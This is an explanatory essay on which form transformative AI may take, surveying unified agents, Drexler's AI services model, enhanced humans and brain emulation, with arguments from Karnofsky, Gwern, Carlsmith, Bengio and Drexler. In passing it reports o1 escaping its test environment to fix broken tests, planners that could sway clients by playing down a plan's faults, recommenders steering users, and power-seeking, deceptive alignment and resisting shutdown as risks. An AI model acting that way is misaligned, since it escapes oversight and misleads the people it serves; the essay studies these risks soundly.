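# Which Form Transformative AI Will Take: Unified Agents, Distributed Services or Enhanced Humans

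## What the competing pictures of transformative AI are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and what form it will take. Some expect a single machine that pursues goals of its own. Others expect a large collection of AI programs, each doing a limited job. A third possibility is that human minds become far more capable, through genetics, brain implants or copying into computers.

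The form transformative AI takes matters for anyone preparing for it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, observes that most current safety methods are designed with a single powerful system in mind. If general ability emerges instead from many systems working together, people may not notice straight away.

The definition deliberately leaves open what form transformative AI will take. Karnofsky (2016) set it out for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, along with a more detailed version that AI can meet in any of three ways. AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition on that scale. It could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more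 than half of world wages in 2016. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition.

This definition is looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task a person can. A system that sped up one important science and could do little else might still qualify. But the definition sets a high bar for impact. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Business writers use "transformative" more freely, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the changes they describe in firms fall far short of an industrial revolution.

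### One job done three ways

Suppose the job is to develop a drug that cures a cancer.

In the first picture, a unified agent finds the cure. A unified agent is a single AI system, or a set of copies acting as one, that plans and acts across many domains to reach its own lasting goals. It reads the literature, picks a biological target, designs a molecule, hires laboratories, raises money and deals with regulators. It chooses each step because it expects that step to bring the cure closer, and it pursues this goal for years. The standard worry is that the goal leaves out important constraints. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) quotes, and then disputes, an example by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares in which a superintelligent system is ordered to cure cancer without harming the patient. Those orders don't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects.

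Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the second picture, Comprehensive AI Services (the services model). An AI service performs a bounded task on request and has no aims beyond that task. In a project to cure cancer, one service models a protein, another proposes molecules, another plans the experiments, and others compare research proposals by cost and likely benefit to patients. No single system is told to "cure cancer", and physicians, regulators and legislatures keep their roles. If the project needs a skill that no existing service has, a service that develops other services builds one that does. General intelligence is then a property of the whole collection. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the example of a future translation program that handles puns across hundreds of languages but does not want to take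 over the world or even to get better at translating.

In the third picture, scientists develop the drug, but with better minds than they have now. Human enhancement covers genetic selection, brain interfaces and close work with machines. Brain emulation goes further by running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the procedure in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and image the slices with microscopes. Software would extract the map of connections between neurons from the images, combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer.

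An emulated chemist could then work at computer speed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, estimates that an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The drug trial would not speed up as much, because patients' bodies would respond no faster.

Raising human intelligence through genetics is not, strictly speaking, a form of AI. Enhancement still belongs in the comparison because it could cause an equally large transition, or change who builds transformative AI.

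### Foundation models, reinforcement learning and utility functions

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data, such as text and computer code, and then adapt to many uses. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes current AI agents as foundation models with scaffolding, meaning software that adds memory, tools and support for reasoning. One foundation model can therefore underlie a translation service, a coding assistant and an autonomous agent at once, so the number of products is a poor guide to the number of separate systems.

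Reinforcement learning is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The learner observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many rounds, the training procedure adjusts the learner so that its total reward rises. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and come to play well without anyone telling it which moves are good. Drexler points out that reward shapes behaviour during training and that the trained system can then do its work without receiving any, so we can't assume the finished program wants reward. Researchers still have to find out, by argument and experiment, whether such training leaves a system with goals.

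A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each available action, and takes the action with the highest total:

expected utility of action *a* = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose a drug developer assigns a utility of 100 to a full cure, 60 to a modest treatment and 0 to nothing. A risky programme with an even chance of a cure or nothing has an expected utility of 50. A safe programme certain to yield the modest treatment has an expected utility of 60, so the developer picks the safe one.

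The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. Philosophers and AI researchers call preferences that meet these conditions coherent. Having a utility function in this formal sense is a much weaker property than having plans for the world. Drexler notes that a system that never acts meets the conditions, and so does one that acts only once, because there is no second choice to contradict the first.

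### What "unified goal-pursuing agent" joins together

The phrase combines several claims, and agency alone has several parts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide it into autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) summarizes their framework and describes efficacy as the ability to interact directly with an environment. In that summary, goal complexity covers breaking large objectives into smaller ones and carrying out plans over long periods, and generality is the ability to work across different roles and tasks. A system can have a great deal of one property and little of another. A driverless taxi, for example, has a lot of autonomy but little generality, because it steers itself through traffic but can only drive.

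Forecasts about transformative AI add two questions: how many systems there will be, and whether the mind is a machine's or a human's. The table separates these from the question of goals.

| Case | How many systems | Goals or tasks | Kind of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified agent | One, or copies acting as one | Lasting goals across many domains | Machine |
| Services model | Many | Bounded tasks | Machine |
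| Enhanced people | Many | Lasting goals, each person's own | Human |
| Brain emulation | One or many copies | Lasting goals carried over from the original person | Human mind on a computer |
| General system without goals | One | Bounded tasks of every kind | Machine |
| Fully automated firm | Many, acting as one | Lasting goals of the group | Machine |
| Patchwork AGI | Many | Varies from agent to agent | Machine, perhaps with people in narrow roles |

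People often overlook the possibility of a general system without goals. This would be one model that answers questions in any field when asked, and then stops. It would be as general as the unified agent but, like a translation service, have no goals of its own. Proof that one general model outperforms a thousand specialised ones would therefore support the claim that transformative AI will be a single system, but would neither support nor weaken the claim that it will have goals.

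Tomašev and colleagues use the term "patchwork AGI" for general intelligence that first appears in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In their example, a network produces a financial report that no single member could. An orchestrator agent assigns the parts of the task. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the revenue and income figures, and a third writes and runs code to analyse trends. The orchestrator then combines the results. This example is far more modest than a network that could do the same across every field of human work.

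Such a network could differ from Drexler's services, because its members may have their own aims and trade with one another as firms do. It could also come to act as a single actor, which Tomašev and colleagues compare to a corporation, whose motives can differ from those of its staff. They also allow for people in the network, and would still count it as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the machines set the objectives and hired human experts only for narrow tasks.

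The line between human and machine minds is also blurry. Bostrom thought that an early, crude brain emulation would probably produce a distorted, only roughly human mind, and that emulation research would probably lead to AI with some elements borrowed from the brain before it produced even a crude emulation.

### From Vinge's routes to Drexler's challenge

The question is older than the technology. The mathematician Vernor Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In the order that Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gives them, they were:

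- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- interfaces so close that their human users count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the first route, pure AI, leaves people out. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely much easier than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He recommended several projects, including letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

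Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which reorganised the field, defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of a chapter-by-chapter guide to the book, lists its five routes: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to *SRG 4*, from the same guide, Bostrom considered brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence, because implants carry health risks and have to compete with eyes and ears that already work well. He expected most of the other routes to lead to machine superintelligence anyway, because smarter people would do better computer science and so bring it about sooner.

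The book separates these routes from the forms superintelligence could take once it exists. *Superintelligence 5* summarises three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on problems that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice at any speed. Each form suits different tasks at first, but Bostrom argued that any of them could eventually create the others.

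The idea of distributed intelligence was in the literature well before Drexler. Alexander points to two other forerunners, the economist Robin Hanson's arguments for an ecosystem of many AIs and a long-running debate over "tool AI". Drexler criticized assumptions that he found common in studies of advanced AI and traced to biology. The assumptions were that an advanced AI would exist as an individual, learn from its own experience, develop by modifying itself, exist continuously and pursue goals in the wider world. Animals evolved to do all of this, but engineers can build systems that do none of it, and Drexler argued that general capability does not require it.

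The dispute continues. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) calls it "dogma" to believe that enlarging a single model is enough to reach AGI, but acknowledges that most AI research still centres on single models.

### Three meanings of "dominate"

A prediction that agents or services will "dominate" can mean that this form of AI will arrive first, do most of the work, or decide how things turn out. In his report, Drexler expects broad services of superhuman quality to be available before agents of the same quality. He also observes that services such as translation and search made up most of the AI in use when he wrote. He is more guarded about the outcome, because a world with comprehensive services could also use them to build a powerful agent.

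Ability alone does not let an agent decide the outcome. Drexler borrows Bostrom's notion of a "superpower", a capability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Only one agent can hold a given superpower at a time, and a very able agent surrounded by equally able security systems would not have one. Human enhancement might also come first without remaining the most capable form, since enhanced scientists might, on Bostrom's reasoning, hasten the arrival of machines that overtake them.

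Each kind of evidence bears more on some of these senses than on others. Progress in genetics and brain scanning concerns arrival, and so do expert surveys for the most part. In the 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which Karnofsky drew on, researchers estimated the year by which machines would carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Their estimates don't show whether the machine would be one agent or ten thousand services. Comparisons of cost and performance between general and specialised systems concern the share of the work. Checking old forecasts against the AI that companies later built shows what has arrived and what people use, but cannot yet settle the outcome.

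Theoretical arguments that high capability leads to goal pursuit, and experiments on whether current models have coherent goals, bear mainly on the outcome. A system with lasting goals might act to secure them against human wishes even if it arrived late and did little of the world's work. Research on whether many AI systems would act as one also bears on the outcome, since a group acting together could decide matters that no member could decide alone. Scenario studies can describe all three senses in one story. A probability model can address any of them, but its estimate means little unless the forecaster specifies which one.

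It may be hard to tell when transformative AI has arrived. The developers of a single general system could test it and announce the result, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields.

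## The case for unified goal-pursuing agents

The case for unified agents developed largely in response to a proposal to avoid building them. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected a future AGI to maximise a utility function, and wanted to find one that would be safe for people. Karnofsky objected that the institute had assumed, without argument, that an AGI would be an agent.

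### Tool AI and the first replies

Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", software that works out what to do and leaves people to do it. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice.

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given dataset D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while the agent carries out A. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows, and Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this. He concluded that people should picture AGI as a tool by default. He also argued that tools should be safer, since a program that only reports its scores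 has no reason to trick anyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied the same year that much of the difficulty is hidden in the summary step. Suppose a tool proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Biologists can't confirm this by looking at the sequence, so the program has to choose an explanation, and a good choice depends on what the listener will come to believe. A program that picks explanations for their effect on people is already selecting outputs by their consequences. Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about ordinary software, pointing out that computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval.

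A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, adds another difficulty. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI run as an agent. The person reading the plan can still refuse, but good advice from a very capable tool might often be to automate.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, questioned even the Google Maps example. Google tests variations of the product on its users, drivers change the traffic by following the routes, and the results feed back into the service. The service as a whole adjusts its behaviour to increase use and advertising revenue. But the company makes much of that adjustment, and the route planner has no goals of its own. Whether Google Maps counts as an agent depends on what one counts as part of it, and the same problem will come up with larger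 systems.

Gwern's main argument makes two claims: agents will earn more than tools, and they will also become more intelligent.

### Acting without waiting for people

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. Let *h* be the share of the original time that people take, and suppose the machine's part becomes *s* times faster:

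overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The speed-up can never exceed 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. Take a ten-hour job with nine hours of machine work and one hour of human review. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes about 1.09 hours, and the review accounts for 92% of that time. Any large further gain has to come from shortening or removing the review. In Gwern's example, a person who causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading system prevents it from ever running more than twice as fast, a limit no trading firm could accept.

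People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams, much as Vinge had recommended. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and the human role shrank to preparing openings.

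Chess suits the argument especially well because the rules never change and nobody disputes who won. It is harder to score how well work meets a client's wishes or a patient's priorities, and a person who supplies them may be worth the delay. Other jobs depend on processes that neither the person nor the machine controls, as when a drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure toward them to persist.

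That pressure favours autonomy, but a trading program or a driverless taxi can be autonomous without being very general. Karnofsky also allowed for tools that gain autonomy gradually, as people drop review steps that experience shows are unnecessary. This would meet much of the commercial demand that Gwern describes, and each system could still have a bounded task.

### Choosing what to learn from

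Gwern's second, bolder claim is that an agent should end up better than a tool even at prediction, the task tools are built for. A tool learns from whatever data its makers give it, whereas an agent can select its own data, decide how long to work on each problem and run experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge.

Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Imagine a program that has to find the dose, between 0 and 1 gram, at which a chemical starts to kill a cell culture. To locate the threshold to within a thousandth of a gram, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests if it picks doses at random, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, because ten halvings shrink the range by a factor of 1,024. For a permitted error of ε, the number of tests grows roughly as 1/ε with random testing and as log(1/ε) with halving. Gwern cites this kind of result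 from research on active learning, the study of programs that choose which examples to learn from.

Similar choices arise at every level of an AI system. Attention mechanisms direct a neural network's computation to the relevant parts of its input. Search programs design better networks than people do by hand. Choosing actions in the outside world helps because it lets a system reach situations that no existing dataset covers. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games of Go. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and reaching positions that human players had never recorded. A robot arm learning to grip also benefits from choosing its movements, because a dataset of random movements would contain almost no successful grips to learn from.

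Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. Gwern states that the proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by exploring.

The argument's weak point is that it uses "action" too broadly. The dose-testing program selects its next test, but its task ends when it finds the threshold. An attention mechanism has no goals, though it selects which parts of its input to focus on. Developers could get many of these gains by adding a separate service that selects data or designs experiments. Karnofsky had already suggested in 2012 that a tool could report which data it lacked and why, and people could decide whether to collect them.

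Language models acquired broad abilities from a fixed set of text without running experiments, which is evidence against the idea that only agents can become highly intelligent. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 trained to predict text, could imitate an agent. A model that has learned to predict what agents write can, with a little extra software, produce an agent's next step. Gwern's argument therefore gives good reason to expect that capable systems will make many choices as they learn and work, but much less reason to expect them to have goals that last beyond the task.

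### Carlsmith's three reasons

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses tighter definitions. A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by its objectives. It has strategic awareness if it plans with models broad enough to cover, for example, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't engaging in agentic planning unless it selects its output to promote an objective.

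Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems with both properties. The first is that they would be useful. Running a company, a laboratory or a military campaign requires understanding what other people are doing and choosing actions based on their likely results, often in new situations that leave little room for trial and error. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it planned what information to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

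Second, there may be too little training data to automate most useful tasks one at a time. The cheapest approach might be to train a single system to learn new tasks quickly, for instance by having agents compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, and then adapt it to each job. Carlsmith compares this to a market for tables in which the cheapest material is flammable wood, so carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables even if buyers don't care whether they burn.

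Finally, planning might arise as a by-product. Training a system hard enough to predict text could produce internal planning that nobody asked for or can detect, because planning helps with prediction. This possibility depends heavily on the first reason, since training would favour hidden planning only if planning improved the results.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the usefulness of agents that plan, and would take substantial comfort from evidence that they have no special advantage. He also sees reasons for doubt, since translation and protein classification seem to need no planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and the danger might deter buyers. He thinks there is a quite poor record of inferring that a machine must have an ability because people use it for the same task. Self-driving cars, in his example, manage without much big-picture understanding of their surroundings.

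The definition also requires less than a unified agent. Carlsmith's planner need not have long-term or constant objectives. It may plan only when someone gives it a task, and have no other aims before or afterwards. All three of his reasons could therefore hold even if AI systems planned very well but stopped when each task was done.

### How training on long tasks could produce goals

Lasting goals need a source, and people who expect unified agents often find it in training on outcomes. Suppose a developer trains a model to run an online shop. Each attempt takes thousands of steps, such as writing to suppliers, setting prices and answering complaints, and the developer scores only the profit at the end. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a rule called REINFORCE, the training program then adjusts the model as follows:

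adjustment ∝ final score × sum over steps of (the direction that makes that step more likely)

Training makes every step in a successful attempt more likely, whether or not the step looked good at the time. Over many attempts, it most reinforces steps that tend to raise the final score, including those that help only much later, such as keeping notes, checking stock and working around an obstacle. If the developer varies the shops, products and customers, fixed routines start to fail. A general procedure works across all of them: finding out what counts as success, predicting the effects of each option and persisting until the result is good. The model then meets Carlsmith's definition of a planner, even though the developer trained it only to make a profit.

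YouTube is a small-scale commercial example. According to Gwern, the company moved from predicting which video a user would watch next to a recommender trained with REINFORCE, which took later effects into account. One of its researchers called this the largest single launch improvement in two years, because the system could "lead the users toward a different state". Once trained on outcomes, the system steered users' behavior rather than just predicting it, though only within YouTube.

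The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio considers this a central danger. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They argue that training a model to imitate human writing may lead it to imitate human drives, and that rewarding it for the effects of its answers then favours answers that steer people. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also argues, more generally, that AIs become more driven as developers train them to solve harder problems. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

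o1 showed initiative in pursuing a task it had been assigned, and the objection to the whole argument starts from that fact. A model trained on shops that close after one simulated year has learned to persist for a year, because nothing that happened afterwards affected its score. Drexler's point that reward shapes a system without becoming what it seeks applies here too. The reply is that the score doesn't determine what the model learns. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes "goal misgeneralization", in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour later. The goals "make this shop profitable this year" and "keep the money growing" would earn the same score in every training run and lead to different behaviour only after the year ended.

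Training models on long-term outcomes could therefore plausibly give them lasting goals, but this argument doesn't show that it usually does. It takes separate arguments to support the stronger claims that consistency pushes capable systems towards a single utility function and that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power.

### Why one agent and not many

Even if transformative AI pursues goals, it could still consist of many separate agents. The case for unity rests on four advantages.

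- **Shared context.** An agent that holds the whole of a project in view loses nothing when work passes from one stage to the next. Human organisations lose a great deal, since people can exchange information only as fast as they can speak, write and read. Bengio and colleagues expect millions of AI instances to communicate far faster.
- **Pooled learning.** Whatever one copy learns, the developer can pass to all the others. Bostrom, in a passage from *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, adds that the economy contains too many tasks to write special software for each, and that some would change before the software was ready. A single system that learns new tasks for itself avoids the problem.
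- **Speed.** Separate agents have to divide the work, negotiate and check one another's results. In a cyberattack or a fast-moving market, the side that observes, decides and acts sooner can gain a decisive lead.
- **Consistent strategy.** A campaign that runs for years on several fronts needs decisions that fit together, and one decision-maker with one set of priorities can supply them.

Pooled learning is the least convincing of the four as an argument for a unified agent. Drexler's report used self-driving vehicles to argue the opposite, since a fleet can combine the experience of every car while each car keeps doing a bounded job, without any joint project. Fast communication is ambiguous too, because it would help a network of specialists coordinate as much as it would help a set of copies.

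In an example that bears on shared context and consistent strategy, Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's strategic planning with four systems. One generates plans, one predicts their effect on long-term earnings, one predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and one splits the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. None of the four is trying to maximise earnings lawfully, but together they plan for that goal. People could take over some of the roles, such as the judging, although Carlsmith expects pressure to remove them as the other parts become faster.

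This weakens the case for a single model but may strengthen the case for unified behaviour. A company that wants one coherent strategy can get it from separate parts working together, and outsiders would then face something that acts like one agent. But the parts can still be inspected and replaced, which would not be true of one large model that did everything internally. How far independent agents, or identical copies, would act together is a separate question.

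### Scientist AI and the pressure to build agents anyway

"Scientist AI", a 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, is the most detailed recent attempt to separate capability from agency. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI is dangerous in the relevant way only if it has all three. Their design keeps the intelligence, sharply limits the affordances and aims to eliminate the goals.

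A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Developers label most of the training text as claims somebody made, and reserve a separate format for facts and hypotheses. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of people who say the Earth is flat. A model that imitates text might learn to repeat the claim. A Scientist AI would look for the best explanation of why people say it, and would probably find that they hold a false belief.

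The design also counters Gwern's second claim. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments, so a system can direct research towards what it doesn't know without being trained as an agent. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that sways voters, users can ask what would happen if the AI's answer had no effect.

The 2026 paper adds a mathematical safety argument. The argument requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that what happens after people use a prediction cannot affect how the developer trains or selects the predictor. To do serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do this, and training does not directly push towards it. In a simplified example, if a disaster required fifty particular errors, each with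 an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all fifty would be 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>. Real errors may not be independent, so the argument depends on assumptions about how training behaves.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, explains that the argument covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that people build on top of it. Bengio and colleagues also specify what labelling the training data must achieve, but don't give a finished method for doing it. In the interview, Bengio said that the group still needed to show, on small models, that the approach improves honesty without reducing capability. A large Scientist AI that matched the best agents at science would be strong evidence against Gwern's claim that tools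 are bound to be less intelligent than agents.

The predictor would not stop anyone from building agents. A user could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the action, report what happened and ask again. This adds the second instruction back to Karnofsky's tool and runs it in a loop, which the 2025 paper lists as a risk. The same paper accepts that competition among companies and among countries selects for more autonomous AI. Companies expect to lose customers to rivals if they hold back, and governments fear for their security.

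Bengio's own plans have moved toward agents. He told 80,000 Hours that the world "is demanding and building" agents with goals, and that he plans to follow a non-agentic guardrail for other companies' agents with an agentic Scientist AI that has similar safety guarantees. Wiblin (2026), who conducted the interview, reports that critics think the method would be less sound in practice and could arrive too late to matter, because the frontier is moving so fast and at such expense.

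Competition makes autonomous agents very likely, because customers will pay for systems that complete long tasks with little supervision. It gives developers less reason to build agents that pursue their own aims against customers' wishes, since customers would regard that as a fault. Agents could still acquire lasting goals from training that nobody fully controls, or from owners who ask for something with no natural end, such as making as much money as possible for as long as possible.

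Policy also affects how strong the pressure remains. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that the "race for power" argument was a reason for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Bengio and colleagues want governments to coordinate internationally, and think this would be easier if a safe alternative offered most of the benefits. Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training a current model of similar size. A company that added an equally capable one to monitor its existing agent would need roughly twice the computing power.

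## The case for many specialised AI services

Bengio's Scientist AI would be one general predictor with no goals of its own. Drexler's services model instead spreads general ability across many systems with bounded tasks. Drexler starts from how people develop AI and asks whether any step in that process needs an agent.

### From automated research to general services

AI comes out of research and development. Researchers discover algorithms and training methods, developers combine them into products, and customers put the products to work. Drexler points out that this work divides into loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, building benchmarks and testing products, and that none of them requires universal competence. The argument from there is short:

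1. As AI advances, people can automate and speed up more and more human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that machines can't yet do are human tasks.
3. So, as AI advances, people can automate and speed up more and more of AI research.

Faster research yields better AI, which then automates more of the research. The whole stock of tools and methods improves without any single program having to rewrite itself. This process had already begun when Drexler wrote. By 2017 researchers were using AI to search for better network designs and training rules, although people still had to decide which options the programs would search.

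Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue for agents, shows how automation could speed up research. If machines take over 50% of the work and finish it almost instantly, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The last few human tasks therefore largely determine the speed of research. Drexler argues that supervision need not hold up basic research, because a better training algorithm affects nobody until someone builds a product with it. People can therefore guide and monitor the research without approving each step. He places slow, careful human involvement in product design, where finding out what people want is part of the job.

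A self-improving agent could run the same process internally, but Drexler sees no reason to build one for that purpose. Before such an agent could threaten anyone, it would have to be good at designing AI. Its developers would already have earlier versions with some of that skill, and could use them for ordinary research immediately. Putting the whole process inside one autonomous system would make it harder to test without improving performance. An automated research industry could therefore make powerful agents, but wouldn't need them to run. The argument is weaker if the cheapest way to automate research is to train one model to do a researcher's entire job, because that model would already be close to being a general agent.

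The model is general because some of its services can build others that are missing. The services that do this building have limited resources and time, like any other. They interpret a request, ask questions, suggest a design, build and test it, and monitor the result in use.

A finished AI system doesn't have to keep learning. Drexler compares it to a human expert who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves hard scientific problems, and whom we would still call intelligent. Software developers routinely separate learning from performing, although we expect the two abilities to come together because people use the same brain for both.

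### How a large project would run

Drexler's 2019 report describes how engineering services could work, and his January 2026 essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, applies a similar pattern to any large undertaking. Suppose a coastal city wants protection from floods. One service talks with officials to learn what they want. Another turns their goals into specifications, such as the height of the storm surge, the budget and the land that builders must leave alone. A model trained to predict human approval identifies a missing requirement, access for fishing boats.

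Several planning systems then compete. One proposes a sea barrier, another higher embankments, and another restoring the marshes. Each generates many designs, simulates and scores them, and discards most, while separate critics look for flaws in the rest. The city council chooses, with advisers to explain the trade-offs. Because people make the final comparison between cost, risk and benefit, the planning systems don't need a single utility function that ranks every option.

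Specialised systems carry out the chosen plan in pieces, each with its own budget, deadline and limits of authority. The system that orders steel, for instance, can't change the design. Monitoring services compare results with forecasts, and the council revises or drops the plan. Drexler points out that human organisations reached the Moon this way, with no single person understanding everything and no unified agent controlling the whole.

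Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI applies to the planners, because they might choose their advice for its effect on the council. Drexler answers by separating two ways of scoring advice. Let V(*p*) be the value of plan *p* if the client adopts it, and for simplicity count a rejected plan as worth nothing:

score by results = P(client accepts *p*) × V(*p*)

score if accepted = V(*p*)

Suppose the barrier is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while the embankments are worth 6 and have a 95% chance. A planner trained on results scores the barrier at 5 and the embankments at 5.7, so it recommends the embankments, even though the barrier is the better plan. It could also raise its score by playing down the barrier's faults. A planner trained on V(*p*), a plan's value if accepted, recommends the barrier and gains nothing from persuasion. This works only if someone can estimate V(*p*) honestly.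 Drexler also admits that competition may favour advisers whose messages appeal to people over advisers that are right.

The 2019 report answers Gwern's point about speed by distinguishing tactics from strategy. Drexler expects people to let machines make fast decisions, as in missile defence and financial trading, but thinks strategic choices usually leave time for human judgment. American nuclear strategy, for example, allows for a very swift response, but officials have planned and revised it over decades. Even when time is short, a leader could pick by instinct from a list of options suggested by a machine, because any system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

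### What language models changed

A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. Drexler revisited the report in 2023, when much more capable successors to GPT-2 were in wide use. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He considered this compatible with his model, because developers adapt general models to particular roles through further training and instructions, and a general starting point makes specialisation easier. Language models had also learned a great deal without acting in the world, which supported his separation of learning from doing.

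Drexler had argued in the 2019 report that an AGI agent would be harder to build than a set of services, because its developers would have to fit every ability into one system. But language models put a wide range of abilities into one system, and he accepted that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He found it worrying that a model trained on human writing can play the part of an agent with harmful plans.

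The January 2026 essay describes intelligence as a resource that people can use to design, produce and adapt complex systems on a large scale. Its claim about agents is more modest than the 2019 report's. Drexler grants that a system persistently pursuing unbounded goals would tend to acquire resources and preserve itself. But he argues that such goals depend on design choices and the structure of tasks and don't arise from high capability alone, partly because developers select models for performing tasks, not for surviving. He still counts human misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model conceals its real aims, among the risks that engineers and governments must address.

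The essay explicitly avoids prediction. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler's work on AI for more than a decade, describes it as neither quite a forecast nor quite a recommendation. Drexler wants readers to see the range of systems that people could build. This makes the later version of his argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. In 2019 Drexler argued that AGI agents offered "no compelling value", which would have been a reason to expect few of them. His later claim, that people can manage without agents, is a much weaker guide to what companies will do.

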